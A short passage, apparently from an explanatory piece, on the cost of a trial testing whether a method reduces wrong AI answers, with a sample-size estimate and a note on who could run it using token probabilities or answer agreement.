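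Such a trial would be expensive mainly because someone has to check the answers. If 10% of answers are wrong and the method reduces this to 8%, researchers would need to check about 3,200 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only the providers of the leading commercial models could run this trial on those models with methods that use token probabilities. An outside company could run it with its own customers, using a method that measures agreement among repeated answers.
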